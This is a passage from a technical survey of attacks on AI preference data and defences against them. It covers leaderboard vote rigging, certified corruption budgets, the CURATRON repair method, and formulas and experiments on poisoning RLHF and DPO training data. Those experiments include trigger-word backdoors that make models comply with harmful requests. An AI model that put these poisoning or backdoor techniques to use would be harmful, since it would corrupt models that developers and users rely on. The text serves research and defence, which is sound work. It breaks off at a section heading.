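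Real attackers can add votes but can't delete other people's. Two teams used historical votes to simulate this kind of attack. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's position in a dataset of about 1.7 million. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attack takes roughly a thousand votes, though the number varies widely. Moving up four places took 381 votes for a low-ranked model and 3,127 for the model in fifth place. At the time, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt. They already had bot protection and rate limits, and were adding defences such as logins.

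A leaderboard could also publish how much corruption each of its claims can withstand. Khosravi and Huo (2026) calculate this in *Certified Corruption Budgets* by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on model A before every vote between A and B. For example, the gambler might bet 10% of their money each time, gaining that amount if A wins and losing it if B wins. If A is no better than B and all the votes are genuine, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%.

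Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The gambler then has about 3.4 million units. Each forged vote multiplied that wealth by at most 1.1, and dividing by 1.1 for each of 126 forged votes still leaves more than 20 units. The data therefore support the claim that A is better than B unless more than 126 of the votes were forged. Flipping a genuine vote turns a 10% loss into a 10% gain, which multiplies the wealth by 1.22, so the claim withstands only 60 flips. The guarantee holds even if the attacker watches the published figures and submits all the false votes at once.

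Using 1.8 million real votes, Khosravi and Huo found that claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the claim about the closest pair they plotted could withstand about 200. When they certified all pairs of models together, they could not place GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In replays where the promoted model was slightly worse than its rival, ordinary confidence intervals certified the wrong order 40% of the time with 100 forged votes and every time with 400.

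The same calculation can certify very little in a typical preference dataset. At the 5% level, certifying which of two responses is better takes five unanimous votes, even with the largest possible bet and assuming none of the votes is false.

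## Repairing preference data before training

A developer who suspects false labels can try to correct the dataset first and then train in the usual way. The loss and the training code stay the same, and the correction step produces a list of suspicious comparisons for someone to check. Nguyen and colleagues designed CURATRON for this purpose. It handles one prompt at a time, and it needs many responses to that prompt, with labels for a good share of the pairs. It has five steps:

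1. Build a preference matrix from the labels, with one half as a placeholder for any pair that nobody compared.
2. Convert each win rate $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This function is the logit.
3. Fill in the missing entries by matrix completion, which infers them from the others.
4. Split the result into a regular matrix and a second matrix that is zero everywhere except at the corrupted pairs.
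5. Convert the regular matrix back to win rates and rank the responses by Copeland's rule.

When every pair has labels, step 3 is unnecessary, and Nguyen and colleagues call the shorter method RORATRON. Uma Naresh, one of the three authors, had earlier reported in the dissertation *Guaranteed and Efficient Learning Algorithms for Ranking and Matrix Factorization* that maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality work poorly against adversarial noise.

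### Why the log-odds have rank 2

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B are $r_A - r_B$. For three responses with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the win rates $P$ and the log-odds $M$ are

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.731&0.881\\0.269&0.5&0.731\\0.119&0.269&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\-1&0&1\\-2&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of rows you need to build all the others by scaling and adding. $P$ has rank 3 because no row is a combination of the other two. In $M$, the middle row is half the sum of the top and bottom rows, so the rank is 2. It stays at 2 however many responses there are, because each row of $M$ is one response's score, repeated, minus the list of all the scores. You can therefore build every row from a row of ones and a row of scores.

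Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *When Can We Rank Well from Comparisons...*, introduced a family of low-rank conditions of this kind. The family includes the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models but is considerably broader, and their algorithm learns a good ranking from about $n\log n$ randomly chosen pairs. (For Thurstone's model, the inverse of the normal distribution function takes the place of the logit.)

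Three responses are too few for rank to reveal anything false. The log-odds of B over A are always minus those of A over B, and every 3-by-3 matrix with that property has rank 2 or less, even if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With four responses, having rank 2 amounts to one equation:

$$m_{AB}\,m_{CD}-m_{AC}\,m_{BD}+m_{AD}\,m_{BC}=0.$$

If we add a response D with a score of 0 to the example, the left side is $1\times1-2\times2+3\times1=0$, as it should be. If nobody had compared A with D, we could solve the equation to get the missing value, 3. If an adversary had reversed that pair, making it $-3$, the left side would be $-6$ and the rank would be 4. But one equation doesn't show which pair is wrong, because changing A–B from 1 to 7 would bring the left side back to 0 just as restoring A–D to 3 would. Larger sets give more checks, since fifteen responses contain 1,365 groups of four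 and each pair belongs to 78 of them.

A rank of 2 means that the entries are consistent with one another, but consistent entries can still be wrong. The altered data in the earlier five-response example fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, so their log-odds have rank 2 and CURATRON would leave them unchanged.

### Separating corruption from the ranking

Step 4 uses robust principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the low-rank matrix closest to the data in squared error, so a few entries with large errors can pull the whole fit towards them. The robust version assumes the data are the sum of a low-rank matrix $L$ and a sparse matrix $S$ (one that is mostly zeros), and estimates both.

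Nguyen and colleagues use an algorithm from *Non-convex Robust PCA* (Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014). It first sets aside the largest entries as possibly corrupted and fits a rank-1 matrix to the rest. It then sets aside the entries where the original data differ from this fit by more than a threshold, and fits again, lowering the threshold each round. After enough rounds, it repeats the process with rank 2. Starting at the full rank would work badly on some matrices, because large corruptions can hide a weak component until the algorithm has removed most of them.

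Some matrices can be split in more than one way. If one response scores 10 and all the others score 0, the log-odds are the same as if all the responses were equally good and someone had falsified every comparison with one of them. Netrapalli and colleagues therefore limit how concentrated the information in $L$ can be in a few rows. Their measure, the incoherence $\mu$, is 1 when the information is spread evenly and rises as it becomes more concentrated.

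CURATRON completes the matrix before removing false entries, so those entries influence the values that fill the gaps. Completion also normally returns a matrix of rank 2, and the published algorithm passes this matrix to robust PCA, which would then have nothing to separate. For step 4 to find corruption, a program has to keep the observed entries unchanged and use the completed matrix only to fill the gaps.

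The logit requires more than one label per pair, because a single label gives a win rate of 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. Collecting several labels makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the better response wins 73% of the time, five labels all agree in 21% of cases. A developer can replace win rates of 0 or 1 with less extreme values, but the size of the log-odds then depends on the values chosen.

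### What the theorem requires

Nguyen and colleagues prove their main theorem for RORATRON, where annotators have compared every pair of $n$ responses. The adversary may change up to $d$ entries in each response's row, in either direction and by any amount, as long as

$$d \;<\; \frac{n}{512\,\mu^2\cdot\text{rank}}.$$

Each pair needs $K$ independent labels, with

$$K\;\ge\;\frac{32768\,(1+\gamma)\,(5\log n+\log 2)}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\mu^2 L\log n}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

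Then, with probability at least $1-1/n^3$, the method misorders at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between any two scores, and $L$ is the steepest slope of the logit over the relevant range of win rates. The constant $\gamma$ describes the final sorting step. *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (Niranjan and Rajkumar, 2017) gives it as 5 for Copeland's rule, so the rule disagrees with the matrix on at most five times as many pairs as the best possible ranking does. The formula for $K$ also assumes that the random errors in the log-odds have no strong pattern across the matrix. Without that assumption, the requirement grows with $n^2$ and is about 5,500 times higher for 1,025 responses.

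The limit on corruption comes from Netrapalli and colleagues, who show that it is the best possible apart from the constant. But the constant matters for preference data. With a rank of 2 and $\mu$ at its minimum of 1, $d$ must be below $n/1024$, so the theorem allows no false pairs unless a prompt has at least 1,025 responses.

Even that figure is too favourable. Working from the definition of incoherence, a Bradley-Terry matrix has

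$$\mu^2=\frac12\max_i\left(1+\frac{n\,(r_i-\bar r)^2}{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. This equals 1 only when half the responses share one score and the other half share another. There are then ties, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the required number of labels is infinite. For evenly spaced scores $\mu^2$ is close to 2, and the first permitted false pair comes at 2,047 responses. For scores that follow a bell curve, it usually takes more than 8,000.

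Nguyen and colleagues print a different formula for $\mu$, which contains the factor $\sqrt{n/2}$. Their formula is only an upper bound, because no rank-2 matrix can have an incoherence above $\sqrt{n/2}$. If $\mu$ equaled that bound, the theorem would allow no corruption, however many responses there were. The definition gives the much smaller value above, so the theorem does apply to very large sets.

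The theorem would require an impossible number of labels there. $L$ is at least 16/3, so with 1,025 responses and $\mu=1$, each of the 524,800 pairs needs at least 9.5 billion$/(\varepsilon\Delta^2)$ labels. A consistent example requires even more. If 2,047 responses have scores spread evenly over 3 units and the developer accepts an error of 10%, the theorem requires more than $10^{19}$ labels for every pair.

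As with Rank Centrality, far fewer labels may be enough in practice. But even with better constants for $K$, the theorem would apply only when the adversary alters less than about 0.1% of the pairs. A lemma that Nguyen and colleagues use in their proofs implies that, given enough labels, Copeland's rule applied to the unrepaired matrix puts at most six times that share in the wrong order. The error is therefore below about 0.6% without any repair, and the guarantee is useful only if the developer needs a smaller error. The pruning method based on inconsistent loops has a higher proven limit on altered pairs, 0.8% when annotators compare every pair.

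Nguyen and colleagues give a separate theorem for data that are both incomplete and corrupted, the case CURATRON is meant for. It requires only about $n\log n$ randomly chosen pairs, but the number of labels per pair grows with $n^4$, and each false entry may differ from the true one by at most a constant times $\Delta\log n/n$. Reversing even the closest pair of responses requires changing its win rate by about $\Delta/4$, and flipping the label on a pair with only one label changes its win rate by 1. From nine responses upwards, $\log n/n$ is less than a quarter, so unless the unstated constant is large, the theorem covers only changes too small to reverse any pair.

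### Tests on small and simulated matrices

RORATRON worked in experiments far outside these limits. In the first, Nguyen and colleagues simulated 500 responses and corrupted a randomly chosen share of the pairs. In one set of runs, each response had about 100 false pairs out of 499, where the theorem allows none. RORATRON kept a low error and outperformed maximum likelihood, Rank Centrality and the Borda count in every condition. Those three methods have no defence against corruption, so the comparison shows that a defence helps, but not that RORATRON's is better than others.

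The corruption was also well suited to robust PCA. It shifted the log-odds up or down at random by 5 to 10 units, while a typical gap between two uncorrupted scores was about 3. Such large shifts stand out, and half of them exaggerated the correct result instead of reversing it. An adversary with a goal would shift the log-odds in one direction, by amounts that look ordinary.

The next experiments used 15 responses from different language models to a prompt asking for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 Turbo rated each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated the ratings as Bradley-Terry scores to calculate the preference matrix. They then deleted some of the 105 pairs at random, gave others false values, repaired the matrix, and compared the result with the original. To help the method, they also tried adding 15 imaginary bad responses, each set to lose to every real response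 73.1% of the time and tie with the other imaginary ones.

| | Without imaginary responses | With 15 imaginary responses |
|---|---|---|
| Most pairs missing with perfect recovery (no corruption) | about 40% | 70% |
| Most pairs corrupted with perfect recovery (none missing) | 10% | 40% |
| Both together | 10% missing and 10% corrupted: about 1% error | 20% missing and 20% corrupted: about 2% error |

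The error is the size of the difference between the two matrices relative to the size of the original. This measure makes any result look good, because all the win rates are near one half. The travel posts' ratings ran from 0.20 to 0.95, so the best post beats the worst only 68% of the time. A matrix with 50% in every cell, which contains no ranking, would have an error of about 15%. An error of 1% or 2% is small by comparison, but it isn't negligible when neighbouring posts' ratings are only 0.05 apart and the better post wins 51% of the time.

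The results for missing pairs are weaker than they look because the experiment uses exact win rates, with no random variation from individual labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exact log-odds add up along any chain of comparisons, so 14 pairs that connect the 15 responses determine the whole matrix. CURATRON needed about 63 pairs without the imaginary responses and 32 with them. It needs more than 14 because it assumes only that the matrix has rank 2, which leaves 27 unknown numbers instead of the Bradley-Terry model's 14.

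This also explains much of what the imaginary responses do. Put three real responses A, B and C and one imaginary response into the equation for groups of four. The log-odds against the imaginary response are 1 in each case, and the equation becomes

$$m_{AB}-m_{AC}+m_{BC}=0.$$

The log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. This is the Bradley-Terry loop condition, which the rank alone did not impose. The full matrix is no longer a Bradley-Terry matrix, because the best and worst travel posts beat the imaginary posts equally often, but its rank is still 2. A method that assumed the Bradley-Terry model from the start would already have imposed the loop condition.

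The imaginary responses also dilute the corruption. Thirty responses make 435 pairs, and the 330 new ones are all clean. If 40% of the original 105 pairs are corrupted, those 42 pairs are just under 10% of the enlarged matrix, the same share the method could repair without the imaginary responses.

Nguyen and colleagues averaged these results over five runs, but used the same random seed each time to choose which entries to delete and corrupt. The averages are therefore little help in judging how much the results depend on which entries are corrupted.

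### From a repaired ranking to a trained model

The main test of RORATRON includes training a model on the data. It uses MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts with responses from 34 language models, with each response graded by GPT-4 from 1 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues divided the grades by 10, treated the results as scores, and calculated one preference matrix per prompt. These matrices were the original data.

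For the corrupted data, they added five short, dismissive responses to each prompt, such as refusals to help because the request was a waste of time. Each new response started with a provisional score based on the average of the others. The simulated adversary then gave it a win rate of 70% to 73% against a random 45% of the existing responses. To make room for the new responses at the top of the ranking, the adversary also changed the best responses' wins over some of the others to near-ties. Together, these changes affected roughly a fifth of the 741 pairs for a prompt with 39 responses.

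RORATRON, with imaginary bad responses added, produced the repaired data. From each version of the data, the researchers took the top three responses to every prompt as winners and paired each with seven of the 21 lowest-ranked ones. This gave up to 1,680 training pairs, enough for about 26 updates of 64 pairs each. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on each version and tested the three models on AlpacaEval 2, where one GPT-4 Turbo model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with another GPT-4 Turbo model's answers. The win rates are corrected for length.

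| Training data | Win rate | Standard error | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 0.44 | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 0.00 | 170 |
| Repaired | 10.84% | 0.53 | 1,718 |

The model trained on corrupted data mostly gave short, dismissive answers, and the repair prevented this completely. Selection can also magnify corruption. The adversary changed about a fifth of the pairs, but if the injected responses took the top three places for a prompt, they were the only winners used in DPO training for that prompt.

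The repaired data did better than the original by nearly four standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. It could still come from variation between training runs, since each result is from a single run and the standard errors don't include that variation. The repaired data may also have contained something useful that the original lacked. If the injected responses stayed in the dataset and fell to the middle of the ranking or below, some of them would have become losers in the training pairs, and DPO would have taught the model to avoid dismissive answers. Nguyen and colleagues had expected no real improvement from such a small dataset, and present the experiment as an illustration of corruption and recovery.

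The clean matrices were computed from scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, so they had rank 2 by construction. The researchers detected the attack by checking whether the rank was still close to 2, and all 80 prompts failed the check. Real labels would fail it even without an attack. A matrix's singular values measure the size of its components, and for the 15 travel posts, the two components that carry the ranking each have a size of about 3.3. With 20 honest labels per pair, random variation alone would add components of about the same size. Labeling every pair 20 times already takes 2,100 labels for one prompt, and distinguishing the ranking from random variation would take many more.

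The scale also matters. With grades divided by 10, a response graded 10 beats one graded 1 only 71% of the time, though most judges would choose it almost every time. The true log-odds on such pairs would be much larger and would take many more labels to measure. Ties are another departure from the theorem. With 34 responses graded from 1 to 10, some will almost certainly share a grade, which makes $\Delta$ zero.

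A more careful adversary could have passed the check. The injected responses were easy to detect because their false wins contradicted the average score that the system had given them on their other pairs. The adversary altered 45% of the pairs between injected and existing responses, just short of the majority at which the false scores become as well supported as the true ones. If all such pairs had been consistent with the same high score, the matrix would have had rank 2 and RORATRON would have ranked the dismissive responses at the top. An adversary who adds new responses and controls most of the judgements on them may be able to do this. However, simpler defences could also have caught the attack in the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues list five dismissive messages, and if the same five appeared under every prompt, a search for repeated text would have found them.

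### Where such a repair could be used

Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4's grades because they knew of no public dataset in which several people had compared many responses to the same prompt. This lack of data is the main practical obstacle to the method. Even InstructGPT's rankings covered at most nine responses, and each came from a single annotator. With one pair per prompt, the log-odds matrix is 2-by-2, so its rank is at most 2 whatever the label.

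A developer who wanted to use CURATRON would therefore have to collect data for it. Comparing all pairs of 15 responses, with 20 labels per pair, takes 2,100 labels for one prompt. Spreading those labels over 2,100 prompts, one each, would train a reward model on many more situations. Labeling every pair repeatedly makes more sense for a small number of prompts where a wrong ranking would have serious consequences, or for a leaderboard, where thousands of users compare the same models anyway.

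Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes a single underlying ranking, so it may treat a minority's views as corruption. They respond that the method records every entry it changes, so someone can review those entries and, for example, give the model a group's preferences as context during training. They suggest dividing a dataset with several kinds of annotator into groups, each with its own ranking, and repairing each group separately. They add that real preferences are sometimes cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. A rank-2 matrix can represent such a cycle, but the method's last step still forces the responses into one order.

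The record of changed entries has some theoretical support. Under the conditions set by Netrapalli and colleagues, the algorithm never marks an honest entry as corrupted, although it can miss small corruptions. Real preference data doesn't meet those conditions, so a reviewer should expect false alarms, and the record alone isn't enough reason to dismiss an annotator.

Other cleaning methods require less of the data. *Clean First, Align Later*, a 2025 benchmark, compares 13 of them under a standard procedure, measuring how well the resulting model is aligned and whether the method carries over to other datasets. Both are better tests than how closely a repaired matrix matches one that the researchers built themselves. *RE-PO* instead leaves the dataset unchanged and deals with unreliable labels during training.

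Pooling evidence across prompts would need some description of the responses. Niranjan and Rajkumar show how to combine such descriptions with the low-rank idea. Each item has $d$ known features, and the log-odds between two items depend on their features through an unknown $d$-by-$d$ matrix. The number of compared pairs then has to grow with $d^2\log n$ instead of $n\log n$, and the method can rank new items that nobody has compared. In their simulations with 500 items and 20 features, where $d^2\log n$ is about 2,500 out of 124,750 possible pairs, using the features gave a more accurate ranking than the low-rank method without them.

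Language model embeddings have far more features than that. With 4,000 features, the number of unknowns, $d^2$, is 16 million, about 250 times the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for summaries. A reward model with linear scores has only 4,000 unknowns because it leaves out the interactions between features. But the feature method has no protection against false labels, and Nguyen and colleagues give this as the reason it can't replace CURATRON.

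## How many labels it takes to steer a language model

Few preference datasets have enough labels per pair for the repair methods described so far, so developers usually train on whatever their annotators supplied. For a simplified kind of policy, a formula gives the minimum number of those labels someone would have to change to alter the trained model's behaviour. For real language models, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned preference data, meaning they planted misleading comparisons in it, and then trained models on it.

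### What one flipped label does

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) work out how flipping a label affects DPO when the policy is log-linear. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ of length at most 1, and the policy gives the response a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y))$. Training changes only the parameters $\theta$. Yang, Xu and Lai sum the usual DPO loss over the dataset and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$, so that exactly one $\theta$ minimizes the total.

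Suppose A beat B in some comparison. The gap between their implicit scores is

$$d=\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\Delta\psi,\qquad \Delta\psi=\psi(x,A)-\psi(x,B),$$

because the constants that make the probabilities sum to one cancel. The correct label contributes $-\sigma(-d)\,\beta\Delta\psi$ to the gradient of the loss, and the flipped label contributes $+\sigma(d)\,\beta\Delta\psi$. Since $\sigma(d)+\sigma(-d)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by

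$$\nabla L_{\text{flipped}}-\nabla L_{\text{original}}=\beta\,\Delta\psi.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\theta$, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every stage of training, whatever the other labels are. The total change is the same for a wide gap as for a near-tie, because the flipped label contributes more to the gradient when the gap is wide, but the correct label it replaced contributed less. An attacker can add up the effects of many flips in advance, without training a model on each combination.

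### The minimum number of flips

Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the parameters the attacker wants, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the honest loss at that point. Its length measures how strongly the honest data pull the policy away from the target. Training settles on $\theta^\dagger$ only if the flips cancel this pull, so their shifts must add up to $-g^\dagger$. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so no single flip can contribute more than $2\beta$. The number of flips $K$ must therefore satisfy

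$$K\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

If the attacker accepts a leftover gradient of length $\varepsilon$, the numerator falls to $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon$. The trained parameters then end up within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target, where $m$ measures the curvature of the loss.

In the earlier dataset of 20,000 comparisons, only 50 pair a response that recommends a certain product with one that doesn't, and honest annotators always prefer the one that doesn't. A single feature is $+1$ for the responses that recommend the product and $-1$ for those that don't, and it plays no part in the other 19,950 comparisons. The reference model is equally likely to recommend the product or not. The attacker wants the same to be true of the trained policy, without changing anything else it has learned. With $\beta=0.1$, each of the 50 honest labels contributes $0.1\times\tfrac12\times2=0.1$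 to the gradient at this target, so $g^\dagger$ has length 5. Each flip shifts the gradient by 0.2, so the attacker needs at least $5/0.2=25$ flips. Twenty-five are also enough, because they leave 25 labels on each side.

Steering the model can take more flips than the formula's minimum. If the two responses in each pair differed by 1 instead of 2, the target gradient would have length 2.5 and the formula would give 13 flips, but a tie would still take 25. The number also depends on the directions of the shifts. Shifts in the same direction add up in full, but $K$ equal shifts at right angles to one another add up to only $\sqrt K$ times the length of one. Cancelling a gradient of length 5 with perpendicular shifts of length 0.2 would take 625 flips.

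Yang and colleagues use this to certify that some attacks are impossible. If $B$ is the length of the largest shift and $\mu$ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two shifts, no set of $K$ flips can succeed when

$$(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon)^2 \;>\; B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

In the example with $\varepsilon=0$, this rules out attacks with up to 624 flips if $\mu=0$, up to 74 if $\mu=0.1$, and up to 24 if $\mu=1$. But $\mu$ is a maximum over the whole dataset, so two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring it close to 1. The certificate also covers only one target at a time, so a defender would have to guess the attacker's target.

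Deciding whether any set of flips comes within a given distance of a target is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection, because an attacker can use more flips than necessary. Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on the Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP), using fixed embeddings from a small language model. Seven flips among 50 comparisons moved the trained policy 0.224 away from the honest one and to within about 0.012 of the target. They had built that target from seven flips, so the test confirms the formula but doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need to reach a target of their own choosing.

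For a fixed target policy, a smaller $\beta$ helps the attacker. The formula has $\beta$ in the denominator, and Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more flips. But $g^\dagger$ also contains $\beta$, and when the target policy is fixed, the two occurrences of $\beta$ mostly cancel. If 30 of the 50 labels in the example are flipped, the labels favour the product by 1.5 to 1. Ignoring the small penalty, the policy raises these odds to the power $1/\beta$, so it favours the product by 2.25 to 1 at $\beta=0.5$ and by about 58 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$.

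### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

An attacker who can only add comparisons needs 50 of them to produce a tie in the same example, twice the number of flips needed. With 500 honest comparisons about the product, the attacker would need to add 500. Another 100,000 honest comparisons about other things would not change that number.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study this kind of attack in general. Their attacker knows the honest dataset, the reference policy and the training method, and can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. For RLHF with linear scores and $\bar n$ honest comparisons, they prove that the attacker never needs more than

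$$\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2+2\bar n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{\xi}\right\rceil$$

additions, where $\omega^\dagger$ holds reward parameters that lead to the target policy. The constant $\xi\approx0.278$ is the largest value of $x/(1+e^x)$. It appears because an added comparison pulls less once the model has learned it, so making the pair more extreme stops helping beyond a gap of about 1.28.

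This number grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset, and so does the corresponding number for DPO. The theorem shows that this many additions are always enough, but fewer may be enough too, so it doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' stronger claim that the attacker needs a number that scales with the original dataset. With 20,000 honest comparisons, $\lambda=1$ and $\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert=1$, the theorem gives about 144,000 additions, seven times the size of the dataset. In experiments on language models, attacks have succeeded with additions of a few per cent.

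For the number that DPO attacks actually require, Nika and colleagues prove

$$\hat n_{\text{DPO}}\;\ge\;2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a tolerance. Here the size of the honest dataset is subtracted, so the bound becomes weaker as honest data accumulate. With 20,000 honest comparisons and $\lambda=1$, it exceeds zero only if the target lies about 75 units from the reference, far enough for the log-odds between two responses to shift by up to 150. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is empty for nearby targets, but argue that attackers usually want something very different from the reference policy. The DPO loss published by Rafailov and colleagues has no $\lambda$ penalty at all, and without one the bound is never informative.

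From these bounds they conclude that the farther the target is from the reference policy, the harder DPO is to poison relative to RLHF. This comparison depends heavily on the penalties. When the reward model and the policy use the same features, substituting $\omega=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ turns the DPO loss into the reward-model loss, and solving the RLHF objective exactly then gives the same policy. The only remaining difference is that a penalty of $\lambda$ on $\theta$ equals a penalty of $\lambda/\beta^2$ on $\omega$, which is 100 times stronger at $\beta=0.1$. With matched penalties, the two methods would be equally easy to poison in this model. Any real difference has to come from how RLHF trains the policy in practice, which the theory leaves out.

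### From a linear policy to a large network

In a neural network, the features change during training. Yang and colleagues show that a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount,

$$\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B|x)\big),$$

but this vector now depends on $\theta$. An attacker can calculate the shifts at the target, at the cost of a separate gradient for every comparison, and find flips that cancel the honest pull there. This makes the target a point where training could stop. It does not mean that training will get there, because the loss of a neural network can have many such points. The minimum of $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ also disappears, since it relied on features of length at most 1 and nothing limits a network's gradients in the same way.

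RLHF adds a second difficulty. For a reward model with linear scores, flipping a label shifts the gradient by $\Delta\psi$, much as in DPO. But the effect on the policy then depends on a separate reinforcement learning stage, which no comparable formula covers.

The theory also assumes that the attacker wants one exact policy. Someone who wants a product recommended would accept any of a huge number of policies that recommend it, and some of these may need far fewer flipped labels than others. Real training also stops after a few passes through the data, usually well before the loss reaches its minimum. For large models, experiments are therefore needed to find how many labels an attack takes.

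### What the experiments found

Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small and old by the standards of 2026. The attacks had different aims. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed RankPoison, described in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, to make answers longer, which raises costs because providers charge by the token. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, with praise or criticism. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a trigger, a word in the prompt that makes the model comply with harmful requests while it behaves normally otherwise. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) did the same with DPO, and also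 tried to make models harmful without a trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used AI-related prompts as the trigger for unrequested negative opinions about AI.

| Experiment | Model and training | What the attacker changed | Share of comparisons | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO | Selected labels | 5% | Longer answers than the honestly trained model on 73% of prompts |
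| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL (11B), repeated training on the best of 32 answers | Added comparisons | 1% or 4.6%, depending on the dataset | Success for 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset |
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B and 13B, PPO | Random labels, with a trigger | 5% | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Selected labels, with a trigger | 0.5% | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5, against 2.3 for random labels |
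| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Mistral 7B, DPO | Selected labels, no trigger | 25% | About the same harm as 50% random labels |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Two models, DPO | Poisoned pairs, with a trigger | 10% | More unrequested negative opinions about AI |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because each experiment measured success differently. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if, after three rounds, at least 10% of answers contained the mention the attacker wanted and that percentage was rising. When the aim was praise, though, at least 95% of answers praised the name for all six names on one dataset and for four of the six on the other. Such a model would be easy to notice, since it mentioned the name even when the question was unrelated.

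Most of these shares are well below both the fifth of all pairs that the simulated adversary altered in CURATRON's injection test and the 30% to 40% at which random flips begin to do serious damage. In RankPoison, however, flipping 1% of the labels did not make answers longer, and the attack needed at least 3% to work.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models in *PoisonBench*, more than any other study, using eight scenarios and two types of attack. They report a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect, meaning that the two form a straight line when one is plotted on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that the effect rises gradually and that no level of poisoning is safe, whereas the RankPoison result looks like a threshold. Both can be true, because a gradual effect looks like a threshold when researchers count only effects above a certain size.

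A larger model isn't reliably safer. Rando and Tramèr found that their 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at about the same share of poisoned preferences, and Fu and colleagues found that the effect of size varied by model family. Neither result extends to the much larger models of 2026. In the early experiments, training on the poisoned preferences was also always the last stage. Current recipes often add further stages, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is an open question whether a planted behaviour would survive them.

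### Why some behaviours take fewer labels

The formula for flips helps explain the range from 0.5% to 25%, because the number of flips needed depends on how strongly the honest data oppose the attacker's goal. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had picked the more harmless of two responses. Nearly every honest label therefore opposed a generally harmful model, and the attack needed a quarter of the dataset.

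Preferences about length were much closer to balanced. In the RankPoison experiment, a reward model trained on honest labels gave the longer response a higher score on 41.5% of test pairs. The attack raised this share only to 50.2%, but the policy's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. A small change in the reward model was enough to lengthen the answers because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores slightly better.

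Adding a trigger makes poisoning more effective. No honest comparison contains the trigger, so nothing in the data directly contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned comparisons. The only resistance comes from the model's tendency to treat a prompt with the trigger like any other prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that even random flips with a trigger had more effect than selected flips without one. Fu and colleagues report that the effect can spread to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data, so a defender who finds the original trigger may not have found everything that sets off the behaviour.

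The results for names only partly fit this explanation. On HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, an honest reward model preferred a reply with planted praise to the original winner in 31% of cases, and one with planted criticism in 14%. Criticism was harder to plant on HH, as the explanation predicts, but it was also harder on SHP, where the honest reward model rated the critical replies slightly higher than the favourable ones.

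### Selected labels and random ones

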